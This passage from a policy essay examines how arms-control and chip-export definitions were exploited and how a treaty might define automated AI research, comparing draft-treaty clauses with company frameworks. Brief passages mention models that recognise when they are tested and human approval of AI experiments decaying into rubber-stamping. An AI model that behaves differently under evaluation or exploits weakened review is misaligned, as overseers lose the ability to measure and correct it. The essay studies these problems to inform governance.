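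Anthropic's results don't settle this disagreement, because the faults it studied were narrower than those in real products and it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Starting with a narrow exemption still seems wiser, because governments can widen it later but cannot withdraw a training method once other developers have learned it.

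## How have treaty definitions been exploited, and what has kept them tight?

Definitional loopholes are usually accidental, unlike the exemptions for defence or safety research that governments deliberately write into agreements. They can let restricted work continue even when an agreement has no exemptions. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes an early case. Before the First World War, European governments outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowable under that rule. A separate rule banned poison as a weapon, which weakened Germany's legal position, but the narrow wording on projectiles still gave it an argument.

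Engineers can't design a product to fall just outside a vague term, as they can with a precise one, but governments can disagree for decades about what the vague term covers.

### Warships built to the limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Each capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) could have at most 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and each navy's capital ships had a total limit, which was 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Navies could build any number of other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, as long as each ship had no more than 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

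Naval Gazing (2018) explains that the negotiators gave up on an overall limit for these smaller ships after a heated dispute, and took the 10,000-ton limit for each ship from an existing British class. Ships of that size soon became standard, as navies that could no longer compete in battleships built "treaty cruisers" as close to the limit as they could. Some navies cheated by exceeding it and understating their ships' weight, but most of the competition was lawful.

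The treaty also counted an aircraft carrier towards a navy's total only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000. Another clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States relied on it to build two carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit for such ships was 33,000. This reading was strained, because the clause covered rebuilding existing ships, and these two were unfinished battlecruisers being converted into carriers.

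The negotiators did anticipate that a country might put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier, so they limited the number and size of a carrier's guns.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 counted aircraft carriers of any size and capped the total tonnage of cruisers, with separate limits for those with guns above and below 6.1 inches. Japan then built large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties lapsed. The treaty also limited submarines to 2,000 tons, although each navy could have three of up to 2,800 (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

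The Washington treaty still had value despite these designs. It ended a very expensive race in battleships for more than a decade, and cruisers were much less powerful than battleships. Its limits worked best where they covered both the size of each ship and the total tonnage.

### Chips built to fit the export rules

American controls on selling AI chips to China are the closest modern parallel to a treaty definition, because they define a fast-changing technology by numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, calculates a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992.

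The October 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, the threshold given in ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The second condition made sense because large training runs depend on fast links between chips. But a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, so NVIDIA could avoid the rule by bringing a chip below either threshold.

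NVIDIA made the A800 by cutting the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s and changing nothing else, according to TechPowerUp (2023). NVIDIA told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit, as quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*. The H800, a version of the much faster H100 with its link speed cut to 300 GB/s, followed in 2023. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* says that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later chip, the H20. The slower links evidently made training less convenient but didn't prevent it.

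In October 2023 the government dropped link speed as a criterion and added "performance density", which it said was meant to "preempt future workarounds" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). Density is the processing score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains the reason: a company could otherwise connect many chips, each below the limit, into a powerful supercomputer. The thresholds for data-centre chips appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

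- A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- Below that, the seller had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days if the chip scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described NVIDIA as "perfectly straddling the line".

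The H20 also showed that the rule set no limit on how fast a chip can read its memory. Inference, which means running a finished model, depends heavily on that speed. The H20 is slow at training, but the Institute for Progress calculated that it is 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. Inference played a small part in developing advanced models when officials wrote the controls, but by 2025 companies were using it to generate training data and to let models practise tasks.

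The government could also restrict chips under a separate rule about their use. This rule forbade the export of many less powerful chips, including the H20, if the buyer would put them in a supercomputer in China. The Institute for Progress pointed out that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, which would have to be spread across around 500 separate data centres to stay below the supercomputer limit. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to export the H20, citing the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers. The government agreed to allow sales again that July, so the rule worked only while officials wanted to apply it.

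### The chip rules in 2026

In January 2026 the U.S. government relaxed its rules on chip exports to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case if the chips score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Previously, they reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the scores of the two chips the rule names.

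| Chip | Processing score | Other relevant figure | Position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,992 | Link speed 600 GB/s | Restricted from October 2022 |
| NVIDIA A800 | 4,992 | Link speed 400 GB/s | Outside the limits until late 2023 |
| NVIDIA H800 | About 15,800 | Link speed 300 GB/s | Outside the limits until late 2023 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | Density about 2.9 | Below the 2023 thresholds; licence required from April 2025 |
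| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | Memory speed 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | Memory speed 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The MI325X is within 1% of the limit, but in this case officials seem to have set the limit to fit an existing chip. The new rule is much harder to design around than the old ones. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared can qualify. Total exports of a chip to China also cannot exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China could not be exported there at all. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

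Under case-by-case review, however, the uncertainty is about how officials will decide rather than which chips qualify. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that the head of the Bureau had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Allowing H200 exports is also a large concession, since the chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

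The chip limits also barely covered Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule that addressed this by restricting chip sales to foreign data centres. Sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, with chips scoring more than 12 million in total, or about 758 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many H200s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for training.

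According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the rule counts data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This test is harder to design around than a limit on distance or cable speed because it describes how the sites work, but lawyers will probably argue about what "unified" means.

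### The broad reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to a few fixed sites on land. Under Article V, neither country could "develop, test, or deploy" systems based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. The ban became an obstacle in 1983, when President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in orbit.

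On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new technologies. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had worked out the argument from two passages:

- Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer took this to mean only the technology of 1972.
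- An accompanying text, Agreed Statement D, provided for talks on limits if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared. Sofaer argued that nobody would need such talks if Article V already banned these systems.

The traditional reading was more convincing. The word "currently" suggests that the listed parts were examples, and the rest of the definition describes what a system does. Agreed Statement D also still had a purpose under the traditional reading, because it dealt with new technology at the fixed land sites, where Article V did not apply. The negotiating record gave Sofaer some support, since Soviet negotiators had resisted clear limits on future technology. But Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, and the Soviet government both rejected the new reading.

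Allies and members of Congress protested, and within days Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise. The administration considered the broad reading fully justified, but would keep its programme within the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that it did not support Sofaer's broad reading. Congress then withheld money for tests that would violate the narrow reading. In 1988 the Senate approved another missile treaty on condition that presidents keep to the interpretation that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in July 1993.

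The dispute lasted almost eight years, and no international body ruled on it. An elected legislature held the government back, because it controlled the budget and had a record of what officials had told it in 1972. A reinterpretation in Moscow would have met no such resistance. The correct reading also could not prevent the United States from lawfully withdrawing from the treaty in 2002.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

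The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. Weapons laboratories study plutonium by compressing it with ordinary explosives. The plutonium never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction in a subcritical experiment, but briefly reaches one in a hydronuclear experiment. The nuclear energy released in a hydronuclear experiment may equal only a few grams or kilograms of TNT.

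During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers wanted to allow tests with different explosive yields. The United States suggested a limit of about 1.8 kg of TNT equivalent, and Russia up to ten tonnes. In August 1995 President Clinton instead backed a ban on any yield at all, and the others later endorsed "zero yield" in their public statements. Under the American interpretation, subcritical experiments are lawful and hydronuclear ones are not. The negotiators left this distinction out of the text because they feared that a technical definition would create new loopholes.

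Critics in the United States have argued since at least 2009 that Russia, and possibly China, apply a looser standard, but the evidence that either country interprets the treaty differently from the United States is weak. Russian officials told their parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty, which matches the American view. China says it supports the treaty and observes a testing moratorium, but has explained its interpretation in less detail. The dispute may therefore be mostly about what the two countries have done. In 2020 the State Department said Russia had carried out experiments that produced nuclear yield, which Russia denied. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

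The argument became more serious in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the United States to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "noncritical explosions", which would be lawful under the American reading of the treaty. President Putin asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were too weak for its experts to determine the cause.

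A clearer definition would not have settled this accusation, because the network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 280,000 times the yield that the United States once proposed to allow. A definition would still be useful, because a government caught conducting a tiny test could not then excuse it by saying it had understood the words differently.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

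The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided both weaknesses better than most treaties. Article II of the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) sets out a general purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical's status as a weapon depends on its purpose, type and quantity. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, exist only for verification, so the ban also covers newly invented poisons that aren't on them.

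The Novichok attack on the Skripals in March 2018 tested this arrangement. No Novichok agent was on the schedules at the time, but nobody could seriously argue that this made the attack lawful. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed by consensus to add two groups of entries, one proposed by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other by Russia. These were the first additions to the schedules since the convention came into force, and they took effect in June 2020.

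Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that closely resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the schedules. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, this agent would have fallen just outside it, as the H20 chip did with export controls. The criterion also covers chlorine, an industrial chemical that is not on any schedule, and international investigators treated its use in Syria as a chemical attack.

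The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion is more useful for condemning violations than for finding them. States must declare mainly scheduled chemicals, and routine inspections concentrate on those, so an unlisted agent can go undetected until someone uses it. Purpose can also be disputed, as it was after Russia used an anaesthetic in the Moscow theatre siege.

Lamberth and Scharre give another example of a definition by purpose, the ban on laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ban sets no limit on laser power, and they judge it a success so far. But they also argue that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that armies do not especially value, which probably explains part of this success. A developer of advanced AI would have far more reason to dispute the purpose of its work, so it would be difficult to define automated AI research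 in the same way.

### Commissions and agreed statements

The ABM Treaty had a body for resolving ambiguities, the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met in private at least twice a year. It handled technical questions well. For example, the treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. After the United States complained about Soviet radar tests in the 1970s, the commission defined it in a 1978 agreed statement.

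The commission could not settle a dispute in which one side was not telling the truth. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, but exempted radars for tracking objects in space. The Soviet Union said this one was for space tracking, although its location and direction suited early warning much better. The commission discussed it for years without result. In 1989, under a more open government, the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down.

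The commission's last big effort failed for a different reason, the lack of US ratification. In the 1990s the United States wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, but the treaty didn't clearly distinguish these from ABM systems. Agreed statements signed in 1997 would have allowed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 km a second if they were tested only against targets with speeds of up to 5 km a second and ranges of up to 3,500 km. President Clinton never sent the statements to the Senate, where they faced strong opposition, so they never took effect. When a clarified definition needs ratification, a few dozen legislators can block it even after a commission has agreed on it.

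The test ban does not yet even have a body with the authority to decide what counts as an explosion, because its decision-making council will exist only once the treaty is in force.

### Keeping technical limits up to date

The Washington Naval Treaty provided for a conference on technical developments only after eight years. Its loophole for small aircraft carriers opened in 1922 and was not closed until 1930, a few months after Japan had started building such a carrier.

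The Chemical Weapons Convention can be updated faster because members can change its schedules without amending the convention, which avoids ratification by every parliament. A change recommended by the Executive Council is approved if no member objects within 90 days, and takes effect 180 days after members are notified. If a member objects, the full conference decides. Even so, more than two years passed between the attack on the Skripals and the date the new listings took effect. The delay did limited harm because the general purpose criterion already banned the agents.

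The United States replaced its first chip thresholds in about 13 months, without having to negotiate. That was still slow for AI hardware, since chips sold in the meantime helped DeepSeek train leading models. Officials used the same power to tighten the limits in 2023 and to loosen them in January 2026, the second time with immediate effect and no prior public comment. The MIRI draft's Technical Body would have a similar power, subject to a veto.

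## What counts as automated AI research?

The MIRI draft does not define automated AI research, because Article VIII restricts the same work whether people or AI systems do it. Anyone who wants to slow only automated research needs a definition. Candidate definitions variously depend on how much of the work AI does, the computing involved, the ability of the AI, or how fast models improve.

### Research that would "materially advance" AI

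Article VIII restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing needed
- methods that would let developers train such AI outside monitored facilities or evade the limits on computing
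- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications stays free if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative in this case. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. A single advance can also reduce it sharply, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it about sevenfold. A different approach to AI might need few chips, so Article VIII also covers approaches other than machine learning. A narrower ban might encourage researchers to develop methods that technically fell outside it.

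To apply the article, an inspector would have to read research plans and code and judge what the work might lead to. Under the draft, a Research Controls division would classify research and answer researchers' questions about the boundary. But the draft puts no numbers on "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", which is a particular problem for small improvements. Few people would call a 10% reduction in the computing needed for training dramatic, but ten methods that each achieved this would together reduce it by about 65%, which is roughly a normal year's progress. According to the commentary on Article VIII, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, so the draft is clearly not meant to allow this. The article's opening words might be read to cover the ten methods together, but no single team would have done anything clearly forbidden.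 AI agents are probably well suited to this kind of progress because they can run thousands of small experiments.

The permission for applications also has a gap. One of the article's examples of a permitted application is "scientific discovery", and machine learning is a science. A company could build a model that was good only at designing machine-learning experiments and argue that it was a narrow tool. Article VIII would still restrict any powerful training method the model discovered, but it might not restrict building the model.

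### Improving the software around a fixed model

The definition of "methods used to create frontier models" in Article II(19) of the draft also matters a lot for automated research. It covers everything from a model's architecture to the generation of its training data, but excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting" (giving a finished model written instructions).

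Developers can make a model much more useful without changing its parameters. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. If the attempts are independent, a program that lets the model try ten times and reliably picks out a correct answer will solve about 89% of the problems. Developers also give models tools, a memory, and other copies of the model to work with. Agents can write and test such software, so they could improve the system they are part of without changing the model inside it.

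The MIRI draft is unclear about whether this would be lawful. Article VIII does not use the phrase that Article II(19) defines. It restricts improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which also seems to leave out software around a finished model. But the commentary says the ban should include advances in inference algorithms, and the article's general words about materially advancing toward superintelligence could cover almost anything. A government that wanted its agents to do this work could reasonably argue that the more specific wording allows it.

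Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because controlling how people use finished models would require more invasive measures, and because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. But they wrote that governments would have to control use as well as training once an AI could substantially automate AI development. If such an AI exists when governments sign an agreement, Article II(19) would leave out some of the most important work.

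### The share of the work that AI does

A rule could instead apply once AI does more than a certain share of the research, but that share depends heavily on what one counts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Agents therefore accounted for about 76% of the hours worked. Before June, their total running time had been below the human total. But an agent and a person may get very different amounts done in an hour, so the share of hours is poor evidence of who contributed more.

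OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning was still a very small share. A research plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this measure probably understates any planning the agents did. Still, OpenAI says people continue to set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

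OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Measures of automation at Anthropic differ just as widely. As of May, its models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged. But in July, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. A treaty restricting research in which AI did "most of the work" would probably cover both companies if inspectors counted code or hours, and neither if they counted decisions.

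Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, avoids having to measure partial automation by setting its threshold at full automation. One of its two tests for automated AI research is whether the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. If the models pass the threshold, the policy calls for stronger security and monitoring, among other measures, but does not automatically stop the research.

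An inspector can't observe this directly, because no company will stop its whole staff from working just to run the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, mainly by its employees' experience of using it every day. Outside testers found that the model could rediscover four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, but that it was overconfident and judged ideas poorly. Such evidence is useful, but careful reviewers could weigh it differently.

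Under the substitution test, a laboratory could also automate 99% of its research and stay below the threshold as long as it still needed a few senior scientists. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 had a separate, lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. By February 2026 it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold then in use, and Anthropic (2026) called the judgement "more subjective than we would like". The current policy has only the higher threshold, although Anthropic suggests in it that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

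### When approval becomes routine

Drafters might try to avoid percentages by requiring human involvement. A treaty could let AI agents do research as long as a person approved each experiment. This approval would be a meaningful check at first, but less and less so as the agents improved.

An employee who spends eight hours a day approving experiments has 24 minutes for each of 20 proposals, enough to read the plan and question its purpose. With 1,000 proposals a day, the employee has about 29 seconds for each, enough to check the title and the cost. The laboratory still complies with the treaty, because one employee has approved all 1,000 experiments.

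Better agents would weaken the requirement even if their number stayed the same. When agents often fail, reviewers have good reason to read carefully because they regularly find mistakes. The frequent interventions at OpenAI suggest that its staff were still reading carefully in the first half of 2026, but its agents' success rates generally rose over the same months. As reviewers find fewer mistakes, careful reading seems less worthwhile, and they are likely to start approving proposals by default. The laboratory could then remove the reviewers with little effect on its research.

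Inspectors could measure how often reviewers reject or alter a proposal and how long they take. A falling rejection rate could mean better proposals or less careful reviewers. Inspectors could partly distinguish the two by adding deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. But a reviewer who catches technical mistakes may still have no reason to stop an experiment that works well and advances AI faster than the agreement allows.

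Anthropic's substitution test handles this better because it depends on what AI could do without the staff, rather than on whether a person signed off. However, it applies very late. An approval requirement applies earlier but is easy to satisfy, so it is a poor definition of automated research, even if it is a sensible safety precaution.

### The amount of computing

The MIRI draft's limits on computing are much easier to apply, because an inspector has to establish how many operations a "training run" used, not predict what the resulting model might do. Article II(5) defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". This includes fine-tuning, and large automated searches for better training settings if those searches update parameters.

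Scher and colleagues chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, though they would have preferred to limit capability itself. Inspectors also don't have to prove anyone's intentions, because Article II(2) treats unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The main gap in this definition is that it doesn't cover research by existing models, because running a finished model does not change its parameters. Counting the computing that AI agents use as well would close this gap, but that would mean separating what they use for AI research from what they use for everything else, which requires a definition of AI research.

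A fixed compute threshold also becomes looser as efficiency improves. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after three years a run just under 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is well above the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The MIRI draft therefore needs Article VIII to keep its thresholds meaningful.

Computing can also determine which companies a rule covers. Anthropic's proposed federal rules, which treat automated research as one of four catastrophic risks, would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research. These thresholds are fairly easy to check and spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but they would also exempt a small company that had automated all its research, at least until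 it grew.

### The ability of the AI doing the research

A capability threshold would restrict research by powerful models but not by weaker ones. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for the risk of losing control, which includes the risk of AI improving itself. A second-tier model has an impact "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks. A third-tier model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods.

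An inspector would have to test each model, and tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. A treaty could include the same rule, which would give developers a reason to test thoroughly but would also restrict some harmless models.

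The AI Futures Project proposes a nine-month rule, which would permit AI research "conducted or assisted by AIs that were trained at least 9 months ago". The rule uses a model's age as a stand-in for its ability, and the group mentions a capability score as a more complicated alternative. Auditors can check a date more easily than an ability, and the public would normally get access to a model before its developer used it for research. Because the rule includes the word "assisted", any help from a new model counts, even if a human approves the work, but the rule would also cover a researcher who asked a new chatbot to explain an error message.

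Auditors would still have to decide which of a model's activities counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be feasible "with some iteration". That seems plausible at a company whose records auditors can read, but much less plausible at a classified site.

The nine-month limit suits a slowdown but would fail in a halt. If nobody trained new models, every existing model would be old enough to be allowed within nine months, and agents could then do as much research as their owners liked. An agreement to halt development would need to limit models by capability instead of age.

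Restrictions on the newest models may also mostly move research to other models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, OpenAI's computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline. This was one week at one company, and OpenAI was trying to improve security, not slow research. But it suggests that a capability limit would reduce total research less than its drafters might expect.

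### Unexpected gains in capability

The last approach measures how fast models improve rather than how researchers work. Anthropic's second test is a "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as double the usual rate of progress. If the combined effect of more computing and better algorithms normally improved models ninefold a year, double the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic compares the rate with the fastest progress it has seen over an extended period without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing, caused much of the increase.

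Anthropic reworded this test in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which can rise much more than the pace of progress. If a project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, AI that makes the coding four times faster makes the whole project only 1.6 times faster. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had raised productivity about fourfold, but did not expect progress to speed up by nearly as much.

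Evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had moved onto a faster trend. The Institute for Progress notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration across the industry as of August 2026. It also cites a simple forecast by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But the Institute thinks even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. In that case, a definition based on results would never apply, however little people contributed.

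The hardest part of the test is determining whether AI or people produced a gain. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved more than the earlier trend predicted, but traced the gains to advances by human researchers. Early claims that AI had produced large gains did not hold up when the company investigated them. Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic report, the company had to share unpublished results of its internal monitoring. Attribution will also get harder, because researchers now use AI for so much that it is difficult to separate their contributions from the AI's.

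A test of this kind can also trigger too late. One criterion for the highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first. Seven months at that rate would indeed produce 35 months of progress. Anthropic's factor of two is better in this respect, but it too measures an acceleration that has already begun.

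Results would be much more useful under a halt. Capabilities should then stay roughly level, so inspectors would not have to estimate a normal rate of progress or work out who deserved the credit for it. Any clear gain would justify an investigation, though it would not prove a breach. Scher suggests that outside evaluators test models for such gains, but warns that some models now recognise tests and that evaluators can't test a model they don't know about.

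### Five borderline cases

The table applies one version of each definition to five kinds of work. The substitution column shows whether AI could do the whole project without researchers, adapting Anthropic's company-wide test to a single project. The computing column uses the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

| Case | Activity: MIRI Article VIII | Share: AI could replace all the researchers | Computing: training above 10^22 FLOP | Capability: help from an AI under nine months old | Result: progress doubles because of automation |
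|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes code and a person approves it | Inside if the code greatly improves general-purpose training | Outside while the project needs the person's judgement | Outside until the code trains a large enough model | Inside | Inside only as part of a wider acceleration |
| Software automatically tunes a medical model | Outside unless it advances general capabilities | Inside if the project needs no researchers | Inside if the run is large enough | Inside if a new AI does the tuning | Outside |
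| Agents improve the software around a fixed model | Disputed | Inside if the project needs no researchers | Outside | Inside | Inside only as part of a wider acceleration |
| AI generates training data | Inside if a new method greatly improves general-purpose models | Inside if the project needs no researchers | Outside until a large enough model trains on the data | Inside | Inside only as part of a wider acceleration |
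| AI helps engineers design AI chips | Inside if the chips are faster or more efficient | Outside while the project needs the engineers | Outside | Unclear whether chip design counts as AI research | Probably outside |

The medical model shows the problem with definitions that depend only on automation. Tuning a model that reads X-rays is among the safest kinds of work in the table and among the easiest to automate fully, so the substitution test would restrict it before most of the others. Article VIII gives a more sensible result because its restrictions depend on what the work is for and what it might lead to. If the company discovered a tuning method that also greatly improved general-purpose models, the article would restrict further work on that method.

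Article VIII is harder to apply to AI-generated data. Inventing a much better way to generate data would probably be restricted research, since Article II(19) lists data generation as one of the methods used to create frontier models. Producing a billion more examples with an old method is arguably not research, although it might improve the next model just as much. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data in training, the models that may produce it, or the subjects it may cover. Inspectors would have to establish what data a model was trained on, and the methods for doing so need more work. The AI Futures Project would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. Otherwise a company could have an outside firm generate the data and count the computing as service to a customer.

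Chip design is the only case in which Article VIII is stricter than its general wording suggests. The clauses on chips omit the words "significantly" and "dramatically", so even a small improvement in efficiency would count. Scher and colleagues wanted this because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Chip design would also be unusually easy to inspect, since only a few companies sell the software for designing advanced chips and only a few factories can make them. Anthropic's acceleration test, by contrast, excludes progress that comes from more computing power. If AI designed much better chips and those chips sped up AI research, the company could attribute the gain to hardware, even though automation had produced it.

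## Who should decide whether an exemption applies, and how narrow can it be made?

Someone has to decide borderline cases like these, and whether a national-security exemption covers a particular site or project. A self-judging clause leaves the decision to the government that claims the exemption, while a reviewable clause lets a court or committee overrule that government. Governments have argued over this difference most openly in trade law.

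### The security exception in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to keep tariffs below agreed levels and to treat one another's goods equally. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member break those promises to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, as quoted in Quimbee's *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or the member must take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

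The dispute is about how much the phrase "it considers" covers. The widest reading lets a member decide for itself both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. A narrower reading lets the member decide what is necessary but allows others to check whether there is an emergency.

No WTO panel had ruled on who decides whether the national-security exception applies until a case between Ukraine and Russia. In 2014 Russia began restricting goods that travelled to or from Ukraine through its territory. Ukraine asked for consultations in September 2016, and the panel published its report, WTO's *Russia* (2019), in April 2019. Russia had argued that nobody could review its decision to use the exception. The panel found the exception "not totally 'self-judging'", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) reported, because whether an emergency existed was a question of fact that the panel could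 examine.

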